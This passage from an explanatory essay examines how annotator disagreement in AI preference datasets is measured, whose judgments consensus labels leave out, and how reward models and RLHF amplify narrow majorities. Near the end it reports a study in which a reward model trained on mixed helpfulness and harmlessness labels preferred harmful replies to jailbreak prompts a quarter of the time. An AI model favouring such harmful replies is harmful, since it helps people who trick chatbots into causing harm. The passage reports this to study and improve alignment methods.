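Inconsistent ratings may also reflect real differences between prompts. In this analysis, the researchers measured inconsistency by comparing how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied within random sets of prompts the same person had rated. Someone who finds most privacy questions harmless and a few very serious will have widely varying ratings for good reason. A filter that removes such people may remove a more permissive or more discriminating point of view along with the noise.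 The researchers leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

Still, their central point seems right. A single judgment can't show whether there is a stable preference behind it, and builders rarely ask twice.

### Reducing disagreement through better task design

Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that how to treat disagreement depends on the task. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one correct answer, so any disagreement is noise that builders could try to prevent. Deciding what an ambiguous picture shows leaves some room for reasonable differences. Identifying sexist language requires annotators to draw on their own experience and beliefs, so their disagreement is information that builders should keep.

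Annotators make careless mistakes even on the last kind of task. To minimize these, Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds, short sessions and a small pilot study. In the pilot, researchers examine each disagreement and ask whether it came from a slip, a vague instruction or the annotators' personal judgment. They can then fix the instructions before paying for the full dataset.

But they warn against defining everything. In one study of violence on television, researchers at UCLA wrote such detailed rules that coders agreed closely, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

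Ghafouri and colleagues, by contrast, advise builders to replace words like "helpful" with concrete criteria, because one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Both pieces of advice are sensible, but they conflict in the driving case. If the instructions define the better response as the one that prevents more physical harm, all ten annotators may follow that rule and choose B, even though the six who preferred A have not changed their minds.

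Asking separate questions avoids some of this problem. The builders could ask which response protects other people better, which shows more respect for the father, and which is better overall. If all ten annotators agree on the first two questions and split six to four on the third, they are probably weighing the same considerations differently.

A well-designed annotation task also won't necessarily produce agreement. Kraus and Kroll gave 80 people definitions, an example and a practice question, and excluded anyone who failed an attention check. The participants then judged whether questions called for a subjective or value-based answer. They scored only 0.21 on a measure of agreement similar to kappa. The 50 questions were difficult cases on which two automatic filters had disagreed. Kraus and Kroll averaged the answers and used the result to choose the stricter filter. A company that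 has to deploy one filter needs some such rule, but averaging discards the disagreement that Kraus and Kroll had argued for keeping.

### Asking the same person again

An annotator's vote depends on both what they believe and how reliably they express it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates the two. The simplest way to do this in practice is to ask the annotator the same question again later, without showing their earlier answer.

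*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often people repeat their own preferences. Participants compared pairs of responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One response in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

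The 68.0% figure is surprisingly low, given that OpenAI's contractors agreed with other people about 73% of the time on a different task. But the sample is so small that the margin of error is at least 10 points, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change.

Suppose, for a rough calculation, that each person has a fixed preference but records the wrong one with probability e. The two answers match if both are right or both are wrong:

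(1 − e)² + e² = 0.68, so e = 0.2

If all ten annotators in the driving case really preferred A and made mistakes at this rate, at least four would vote for B about 12% of the time. In a dataset of 10,000 such pairs, about 1,200 would have four or more votes for B because of mistakes alone.

A second vote would help to show whether a six-to-four split reflects stable preferences or chance, provided the builders know who voted for what. If the same four people choose B again, their preference is probably stable. If each annotator has a 40% chance of choosing B each time, only 1.6 of the ten on average will choose it twice. The total could still be six to four both times, even if most of the people choosing B had changed.

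Giving the same answer twice doesn't prove that an annotator's vote expresses a value. An annotator who always takes "better" to mean "better for the father" will repeat their answer, and so will one who misses the same sentence both times. People may also remember their first answer. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing at least 20 other items before a repeat, and preferably repeating the item in a separate session. A changed answer doesn't prove that the first vote expressed no value, since the annotator may have thought about the question in the meantime.

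### Correcting a fact and clarifying the prompt

If an annotator switches their vote after the builders point out the sentence about getting lost, they very probably voted as they did because they had missed it. If they keep their vote, missing the sentence probably wasn't the reason for it, although some people are reluctant to admit a mistake.

The test is harder to interpret when the builders add a new fact. If one annotator would take the keys when the risk is above 10% and another only when it is above 20%, they disagree at 15%. They will agree if new information lowers the risk to 5% or raises it to 30%, even though neither has changed their threshold. So agreement after a new fact doesn't show that the earlier disagreement was a mistake.

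Continued disagreement is ambiguous too. Two people can read the same facts and estimate the risk differently, one at 5% and the other at 30%. Asking each annotator for an estimate would help. If the estimates are similar but the choices differ, the annotators probably disagree about what risk is acceptable.

Clarifying the prompt also reduces disagreement. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) added follow-up questions and answers to vague requests, so that evaluators knew more about what the user wanted. Agreement between evaluators rose by 3 to 10 percentage points. Vague prompts therefore caused some of the disagreement, but a rise of this size suggests that clarification alone won't remove most of it.

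The added context sometimes changed which of two AI models won the comparison, which should worry builders who choose the context themselves. In the driving case, a note that the usual road was closed would favour A, and a note that the father has dementia would favour B. Either note could make annotators agree almost unanimously, but the real user supplied neither. A fairer test would show annotators both versions. Someone who chooses A for the closed road and B for dementia was mostly responding to an assumption about the cause, while someone who chooses B both times is more generally reluctant to accept risk to others.

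### Asking for reasons

A written reason can reveal a mistake that a vote alone would not. If an annotator writes that B "ignores the need for a driving assessment" when B does address it, the builders can see that this person misread B. Reasons can also show that two people voted for A on different grounds.

However, people's accounts of their own choices are not always reliable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. In 200 cases, Wu secretly presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not point out the switch in 91% of these cases.

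One participant chose a response that explained how the planet Venus came to be linked with Lucifer. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". A dataset builder reading that explanation would have no reason to suspect that the participant had chosen the first response.

The result doesn't show that 91% of preferences are illusory, because participants no longer had the two responses side by side, the texts were unfamiliar, and little depended on the answer. Some may have noticed the switch but assumed that the website was faulty. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests that they remembered it. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which researchers secretly reversed people's answers about moral and political issues. People noticed 33% to 50% of those reversals, so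 moral positions seem harder to switch unnoticed, although at least half of the reversals still went unnoticed.

The four annotators who chose B would probably notice if a page said they had chosen to let the father keep his keys, because the two responses recommend opposite actions. Builders can further reduce the risk of annotators missing such an error by asking for their reasons while both responses are still visible. Even then, the reason an annotator gives is better evidence of how they can justify the vote than of what caused it.

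Agreement also depends on who assesses the reasons. In *VariErr NLI*, agreement reached 0.50 after annotators reviewed their own reasons. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues instead kept only the reasons that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, it rose to 0.69. But this rule can remove a view that an annotator still holds. In the driving case, the other annotators might reject a reason because it contains a mistake or because they care less about strangers on the road.

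### Checking for contradictions

Builders can also check whether one person's choices are consistent. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should normally prefer A to C. If they prefer C to A, the three choices form a cycle. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which describes a dataset of preferences between long answers, applies this test to AI judges. The cycle rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates don't measure how often human annotators contradict themselves.

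Passing the test is weak evidence of a real preference. Three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, and only the two cycles fail, so a person who tosses a coin each time will pass 75% of the time. Someone who always chooses the longer response will pass every time.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites evidence that human preferences can be cyclic. Such a cycle doesn't prove that the annotator made an error. Suppose response A lets a father keep driving, B has him stop, and C lets him drive only in daylight. An annotator might prefer A to B out of respect for the father, B to C because a clear rule is easier to follow, and C to A because it is safer. Each choice is sensible, but the annotator would have some difficulty naming an overall favourite.

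Checking whether annotators are consistent requires each person's own votes. If three annotators rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so the consensus labels contradict one another even though every annotator is consistent.

A related check is to compare annotators' choices across prompts that involve the same value. The builders might ask the ten annotators about a bus driver who hides a history of fainting. If the four who chose B again put the public first, they probably have a general view about risk to others. If they don't, they may see a relevant difference between a father and a bus driver.

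### Testing the six-to-four split

Going by the annotators' notes, the split in the driving case comes from values, but Wu's experiment is a good reason to check. Suppose the builders have the ten annotators vote again in private two weeks later, and annotator 6 switches from A to B while annotator 7 switches from B to A. The count is still six to four, but these two don't seem to have a settled view.

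The builders then point the other eight annotators to the sentence about getting lost. Annotator 1, who had missed it, switches to B. Finally, the builders add that the usual road was closed that day. Annotator 8, who had assumed the father's memory was failing, switches to A.

| Stage | Prefer A | Prefer B | No settled view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First vote | 6 | 4 | Unknown |
| Second vote two weeks later | 5 | 3 | 2 |
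| After pointing out the missed sentence | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| After adding that the road was closed | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The majority vote is for A at both the first and last stages, but the individual votes have changed. The votes in the last row also concern a slightly different question, because the user never mentioned a closed road.

The builders could then ask the remaining eight how likely the father is to cause a serious accident before his assessment. If the five who prefer A and the three who prefer B give similar estimates, that is about the strongest evidence these tests can provide that the two groups differ in values. If the three put the risk several times higher, at least part of the disagreement is about the size of the risk, which none of them can look up.

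## Whose judgments the single label leaves out

Suppose the ten annotators from the driving case judge 100 more questions and split six to four on every one. The consensus labels go against 400 votes. Those votes could come from all ten people about equally, or from the same four people each time. The finished dataset would look the same either way, but in the second case none of the 100 labels would match those four people's judgments.

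Builders who have kept the individual votes can count how often each annotator is outvoted. If this is due to chance, each person should be outvoted about 40 times, and nearly all of them between 30 and 50 times. Someone who is outvoted 75 times either sees things differently from the others or is careless.

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, made an early comparison of individual annotators' labels with the majority label. They used labels for hate speech, sentiment and emotions in text, not preferences between AI responses. For disgust, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label. Some of them may just have used the category rarely, since an annotator who never marks disgust gets a kappa of 0 however often they match the majority.

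For sentiment, the researchers could also compare social groups. Agreement with the majority label averaged a kappa of 0.42 among white annotators and 0.37 among Black annotators, a statistically significant gap. Men and women did not differ significantly, and neither did liberals, moderates and conservatives. But agreement varied much more within each racial group than between the two groups, with a standard deviation of 0.26 or 0.27 within each. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black annotator would agree with the majority label more than a randomly chosen white annotator about 45% of the time. Part of the variation within groups is noise, because each annotator labelled only about 40 texts.

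The majority label is an awkward standard for comparing annotators. It includes each annotator's own vote, so if three annotators all toss coins, each will match the majority 75% of the time. It also depends on the size of the groups. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another prefer the more cautious response, and the first group supplies 80% of the annotators. With enough annotators, the majority will almost certainly pick the cautious response, so members of the first group will agree with the label about 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the second. If the groups swapped sizes, these figures would swap too, even though each group's preferences stayed the same.

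Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, avoid both problems by comparing people with one another:

group association = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

A ratio of 1 means that members agree with one another as much as they agree with outsiders. To test whether a pattern could arise by chance, the researchers shuffle the raters' demographic profiles many times, keeping the ratings and group sizes fixed. They then check how often a random group shows a pattern as strong as the real one.

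### Safety ratings from 104 people

This test needs many people to judge the same items, which is rare. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. 104 raters living in the US each judged all 350. They answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a "yes" to any of them counted as a rating of "unsafe".

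The table gives some of the results that Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues obtained from these ratings, using a measure of agreement similar to kappa.

| Group | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| All women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latina women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
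| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

The researchers found no pattern beyond chance for gender or age alone, but they did find patterns when they combined gender with race. White men called conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe, while raters overall did so about twice as often. White women agreed more with raters outside their group than with one another. A builder who treated white raters as a single group would have missed both findings.

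The groups are small, and only the ratio for white men, which is based on nine people, remains significant after correcting for the number of tests. The figures in the third column are low for every group. Even two Latina women, members of the most cohesive group in the table, would often disagree about whether a conversation was safe.

In a second dataset, a far larger group of 4,309 raters from 21 countries judged how offensive social media posts were. Agreement was 0.143 among North Americans and 0.110 between them and everyone else, and the gap was similar for people in Sub-Saharan Africa. In the regions around India and China, people agreed with each other hardly more than with outsiders. Agreement within every region was below 0.15, so although region clearly matters, most of the disagreement is between people in the same region.

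A single label can also leave out the majority's judgment. Google's trust and safety experts labelled the 350 DICES conversations too, and their label differed from the raters' majority vote on 34% of them. The experts labelled 30% of the conversations unsafe when the raters' majority did not, and the reverse happened on 4%. The experts may have recognized dangers that the raters missed, or they may have applied a stricter policy, which they had helped to write. If a company keeps only the expert label, users of the dataset can't tell which.

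### Preferences across countries

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) extends the question to preferences between AI responses. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants scored every answer from 1 to 100. The researchers asked participants to have many of these conversations about values or controversial subjects, so PRISM should contain more disagreement than everyday use would.

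The models' ranking depended on who was judging. One model rose seven places among participants in Africa, and another fell seven places in Asia. Some of this movement is noise, since even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings. Some may also reflect the topics people chose to discuss, but preferences still differed between participants who opened with the same question. One such group was the 14 people, half of them religious, who asked whether God exists.

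Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a small group chooses one model for everyone. They repeatedly drew 100 people from the US sample and picked the model those people rated highest. When all 100 were men, the rest of the population tended to get a model it liked less. When all 100 were white, people who weren't white did worse than with a representative 100, even though the population as a whole did better on average.

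Even the most popular model in the US sample gave the participant's favourite answer only 45% of the time. That is a good score, since a random pick from the four answers would be the favourite 25% of the time. The same person may prefer the model on one question and not on the next, so the result doesn't mean that a fixed 55% of Americans dislike it.

Not every preference differs between social groups. *HumT DumT* (2025) finds that PRISM participants generally preferred answers with a less human-like tone, with no significant differences by race, gender, age or experience with language models.

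Age mattered more than ethnicity or politics in a much larger comparison by the research company Prolific. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK talk to two models at once and choose the better one. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked second among British people under 35 and tenth among those 55 or over. Many of the lower-ranked models among the 28 tested were too close to separate, so a shift of two or three places can reflect a very small difference in preference.

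Researchers at Meta found wide variation within countries. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses to everyday prompts. The researchers had selected most of these responses to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. In all five countries the typical person was near the middle, but a substantial share leaned clearly in each direction. A separate consensus label for each country would still leave out many of its people.

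The same survey shows that voters can't express some preferences because none of the candidate responses reflect them. When 21 language models answered the prompts in English, they leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. A grieving user who wants a response that draws on their faith will end up voting for a secular one if all four candidates are secular. When the researchers told a model to write four responses with diverse values, the share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%.

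Community Alignment, a public dataset built with this method, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. In PRISM, by contrast, only one person judged each prompt, so no one could be outvoted. Community Alignment is one of the few preference datasets in which researchers could check whether the same people are repeatedly outvoted.

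### How much a person's background explains

Even when two groups rate responses differently on average, a person's group may be a poor predictor of that person's ratings. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. Yet agreement about toxicity, on a measure similar to kappa, was only 0.38 among women and the same among men. It was highest among Black participants, at 0.44, and lowest among conservatives, at 0.33.

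*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) finds that facts about annotators' backgrounds explain between 1.4% and 10.6% of the variation in ten datasets of subjective labels. Even an effect this small can decide a vote. If 60% of one group and 40% of another group of equal size prefer the cautious response, group membership explains only 4% of the variation in their choices, but each group voting alone would produce the opposite label.

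More detailed profiles explain more of the variation in people's judgments. *iNews* (2025) records people's emotional reactions to news posts. The posts alone explained 13.1% of the variation in how strongly people reacted, and adding detailed personal profiles raised this to 28.6%. A model that treated each reader as an individual reached 31.7%, so the profiles missed some of the differences between readers. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports that models reflected disagreement better when they were told which annotator was judging than when they were given only the text. Both results suggest that individuals have fairly stable habits of judgment, which their demographic groups only partly capture.

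Attitudes may be more useful to know than demographics. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people's use of social media, and whether they consider toxic posts a problem, greatly help to predict how they label hate speech. Race helps too, but gender and education don't. For the driving case, asking annotators whether they have ever cared for an elderly parent would probably be more informative than asking their gender.

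*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) gives a good reason not to have a language model stand in for members of a group that a dataset's builder can't recruit. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in simulated people's. Votes from simulated people would add a stereotype of the group to the dataset and leave out members whose views differ from it.

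### Several acceptable answers in Malaysia

A consensus label can also leave out responses that hardly anyone objects to. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the question of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A Malaysian could reasonably accept either year. If most annotators choose 1957, the dataset will record 1963 as the worse answer. The problem arises partly because the question is ambiguous, and a response that explained both dates would probably satisfy nearly everyone.

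The researchers took topics from Malaysian online discussions and had a language model turn them into prompts about subjects such as language, religion and work. Three models each wrote a response to every prompt. The 20 participants were nine Chinese Malaysians, five Malays, two Indians and four people from indigenous groups in Sabah and Sarawak. For each of 107 prompts, three participants chosen at random judged the responses. They marked each response as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. They could accept as many responses as they liked.

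On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), two or more responses had majority support, meaning that at least two of the three participants accepted each one. On 21 prompts only one response had majority support, and on the remaining prompt none did. On a prompt about the use of Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a response that gave practical workplace advice, and two also accepted a response about the tension between national identity and the way businesses communicate. A rule that keeps only one response would discard the second, even though a majority accepted it.

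The 79% (85 of 107 prompts) is weak evidence that the responses reflect different cultural viewpoints. Participants accepted the response in 625 of 963 judgments, or 65%. If each judgment had an independent 65% chance of acceptance, a response would win at least two of three votes 72% of the time, and about 86 prompts would have two or more such responses. The written reasons suggest that participants did not choose at random, but we would expect a similar count from people who accept most of what they read, whether or not the responses differ in cultural viewpoint.

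Chua and colleagues also report that picking a single winner made the first response look dominant, with 57 wins against 36 and 14 for the other two. Counting every response with majority support gives nearly even totals of 79, 80 and 73. However, 44 prompts had no outright winner, so the first response's lead may come from the tie-breaking rule.

A prompt can also have several acceptable responses without people disagreeing. On 23 prompts, all three participants accepted the same two or three responses. Marking one of those responses as preferred overrules no participant, but it records a preference that none of them expressed.

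Chua and colleagues state most of the study's other limits themselves. Twenty people can't represent Malaysia, and because each panel had three people chosen at random, a prompt about Sabah may have reached nobody from Sabah. The researchers think this makes 79% an underestimate, but a panel that knew an issue better might equally accept fewer responses. They also didn't train a reward model, so the experiment doesn't show how an assistant trained on the single winners would behave.

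Malaysians disagree about some questions of value. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young people in which 49% supported special privileges for Malays and indigenous groups, and 48% preferred equal treatment. Among Malays, whom many people would expect to be united, 73% supported the privileges and about a quarter did not.

### Which minority judgments deserve weight

Fleisig and colleagues separate two meanings of "bias". An annotator whose labels are far from the average is statistically biased, but not necessarily prejudiced or careless. Someone from the community a post is about may understand it better than the other annotators, in which case the average is wrong. Fleisig and colleagues therefore want builders to treat lived experience as expertise. In the driving case, an annotator who has looked after a parent with dementia may know what getting lost on the way home can indicate.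 That is a strong reason to listen to this annotator, and the others can then check the claim.

Another argument, from Fleisig and colleagues, is that a model's decisions affect some people more than others, and averaged labels can disregard the people most affected. This is persuasive when one group bears nearly all the harm, as with abuse aimed at a minority. It doesn't settle the driving case, where the father could lose his independence and a stranger could be killed.

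Annotators also have a stronger claim to be represented if they are consistently outvoted. An annotator who loses 40% of votes by chance has little to complain about, because everyone else loses as often. But if the same people lose nearly every vote about a subject such as religion, the assistant will follow other people's values on that subject. Belonging to a group is a weaker basis for a claim. The nine Asian women in DICES agreed so little with one another that none of them could speak for the rest.

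Some minority judgments are mistaken or harmful. Kirk and colleagues ask whether there are limits to "legitimate" feedback, since people may prefer things that are bad for them or for others. Suppose one annotator in ten consistently prefers responses that mock a religious minority. These annotators understand the task, have the facts right and would give the same answer next month. Their preference reflects a genuine difference in values, but it would still be wrong to train an assistant to satisfy it.

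People can sincerely prefer something false or cruel, so sincerity isn't enough to justify a preference. But majorities can prefer such things too. Builders should therefore judge whether a preference is harmful by what it would lead an assistant to do, not by how many people share it.

Builders have to make that decision, and they can easily make it without noticing. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their original 123 raters for poor work, which included rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Most of the 19 were probably careless, but the rule against identical labels would also remove someone who read all 350 conversations and sincerely thought every one was safe. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that telling sincere beliefs from rater error needs more work.

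A builder who discards a minority judgment should at least be able to say whether it was careless, false or harmful. Three annotators still preferred B after voting twice, rereading the prompt and learning about the closed road. Their judgment was none of these things. They want to protect strangers from a serious accident, and the only objection to their judgment is that five other people disagreed.

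## What reward models and AI judges learn from consensus labels

In the driving case, keeping only the consensus label instead of all ten votes first affects the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses.

### How training sets the score gap

Training adjusts the scores to reduce a quantity called the loss, which is high when the reward model gives a low probability to the recorded choices. If a share s of the votes for a pair went to A, and P is the Bradley-Terry probability that an annotator picks A, then

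loss = −s × ln(P) − (1 − s) × ln(1 − P)

The slope of this loss with respect to the gap is proportional to P − s, so the loss is lowest when P equals s. For s = 0.6, the best gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. The best gap is the same whether builders enter one row with the soft label 0.6 or ten rows with one vote each.

With a majority label, s is 1. P − 1 is negative at every finite gap, so training always pushes the gap up.

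| Score gap | P | Push with the soft label 0.6 | Push with the majority label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.10 up | 0.50 up |
| 0.405 | 60% | None | 0.40 up |
| 2 | 88% | 0.28 down | 0.12 up |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.39 down | 0.007 up |

The upward push on the gap weakens but never reaches zero, so the gap keeps growing unless training is limited or other pairs counteract the push. Other pairs won't counteract it if they have the same problem. Suppose a dataset has 100 similar questions, each with a six-to-four majority for the answer that respects the father's wishes. All 100 majority labels would favor that answer. If one randomly chosen annotator had judged each question instead, about 40 labels would favor the other answer, and the gap would settle near 0.405.

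Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the labels, a method called direct preference optimization. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows that when every label counts as certain, the best-fitting assistant never gives a rejected response. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model slows training toward that result but doesn't change it. The fit is perfect whenever the rejected response has zero probability and the preferred one has any probability above zero, so the assistant could mostly give a third response that no annotator judged. The proof gives every response its own parameter, which real networks don't have, so it describes a tendency rather than what a finished assistant will do.

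### From 60% of the votes to 98% of the answers

Even a reward model with exactly the right gap can produce an assistant that almost always gives A. Without a drift penalty, the assistant earns the highest average reward by always giving the top-scoring response. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 51% to 49% split, where the first response scores only slightly higher but the best policy is to give it every time.

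With the standard penalty, the best policy follows a known formula:

A's final odds against B = A's starting odds against B × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

Here β (beta) is the strength of the penalty. The gap is 0.405, and we assume both responses were equally likely at the start. When β is 1, the exponential is 1.5, and the assistant gives response A 60% of the time. When β is 0.1, the exponential is 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and the assistant gives response A 98% of the time.

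| A's share before training | A's share after, β = 1 | A's share after, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 60% | 98.3% |
| 90% | 93.1% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 14.3% | 86.5% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 36.8% |

Only one cell matches the annotators. As Xiao and colleagues point out, the assistant is sure to match the reward model's split only if β is 1 and the starting model favors neither response. The effect of the penalty β depends on the scale of the scores, because setting β to 0.1 has the same effect as setting it to 1 and multiplying every score by ten.

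Keeping the votes still helps. Suppose training on the majority label stopped at a gap of 2, β is 0.1, and the assistant starts out equally likely to give A or B. After training, it would give B about once in 485 million answers. With the votes kept, it would give B about once in 59 answers, which is still far less often than four in ten.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the problem to the starting model, whose leanings the penalty preserves. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximizing average reward, and treats the penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. The formula allows both explanations, because a weak penalty magnifies small differences in score and a strong one preserves what the assistant already tended to write.

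Real starting models can strongly favor one response over another. Xiao and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small language models, and compared how likely the model was to write each one. One response was usually far more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. Length may explain much of this, because a text's probability is a product with one factor for every word or part of a word, so longer texts tend to be less likely. The comparison also covers only exact wordings, and an assistant can word the advice to let the father keep his keys in thousands of ways. A tiny probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence of how often the assistant gives that advice.

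It isn't obvious that an assistant should match the 60%, either. If users are divided like the annotators, an assistant that always gives A gives 60% of them the answer they prefer. If it instead chooses at random, giving A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, that falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. Matching makes more sense when someone asks the assistant what people think. Xiao and colleagues mention a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, whose decision may depend on whether customers are split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. For advice about the father, the stronger complaint is that training turned a narrow majority into near certainty without anyone deciding that it should.

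### What a single score can't express

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only as a smaller gap between the two responses' scores. The gap looks the same whether people are firmly divided, each slightly unsure, or nearly indifferent between two responses of similar quality.

With three responses, the single score can fail to reproduce even the vote shares. Suppose a third response, D, allows the father to drive only in daylight. Six annotators rank the responses A, D, B, and four rank them B, D, A. Then 60% prefer A to D, 60% prefer D to B, and 60% prefer A to B. But gaps between scores have to add up, so A's lead over B must equal its lead over D plus D's lead over B. The best compromise predicts 57%, 57% and 63%. The error is modest here but would be larger with stronger majorities.

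Distributional reward models predict a spread of scores for each response, which lets them represent disagreement but doesn't by itself show how much there is. Fang and colleagues prove that doubling all the average scores and all the spreads leaves every predicted vote the same. Pairwise votes alone therefore can't determine the size of the averages or the spreads.

Strength of preference is missing for a similar reason. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college in the US. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid program for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 20 points. The average effect is

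0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = +3.2

If the low-income students gained only 1 point, the average would be −0.6, and the votes would still be four to one against the information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover even the order of the average benefits from comparisons alone, however many comparisons it has.

That limit has the advantage of preventing a few people with very strong preferences from outweighing everyone else, which could happen under a rule that gave full weight to intensity. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also show that reward models rank responses by average benefit if the variation between people follows the same pattern for every response. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because the grant matters enormously to some users and hardly at all to others.

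### An election by Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a vote but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was. They prove that, with unlimited votes and every pair compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average share of votes a response wins against the alternatives.

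Suppose the builders of the driving dataset add Response C, which advises selling the father's car today without any assessment. The six annotators who put the father's independence first rank the responses A, B, C, while the four who put strangers first rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Votes won against A | Votes won against B | Votes won against C | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
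| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each alternative, but B has the highest average share of the votes. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these votes puts B's score 0.31 above A's and predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, although only 40% do. If the three responses start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the trained assistant gives B about 95% of the time. Majority labels would have ranked A first.

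B may be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last and four people rank A last. But the way B won is harder to defend, because A would have come first without C, which nobody wanted. The ranking therefore depends partly on which responses the builders happened to generate, even though no annotator changed their mind about A and B.

Borda counts are also vulnerable to strategic voting. If the six pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. Hired annotators rarely know which other comparisons a dataset contains, so they have little chance to vote strategically. An organized group of users rating a public chatbot might have a better chance.

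Giving annotators different instructions also creates hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with a dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness choices, one on the harmlessness choices, and one on both. They then gave the models pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers.

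| Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with annotators about helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model retained most of the ability to judge helpfulness but preferred the harmful response a quarter of the time. The builders could have prevented this by telling the model which instruction was behind each label, because they had that information. But builders usually have no record of why annotators weigh independence and safety differently. These figures come from scoring only the reward models, so they don't measure how often a jailbreak would succeed against a finished chatbot.

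### Reward models on pairs that divide people

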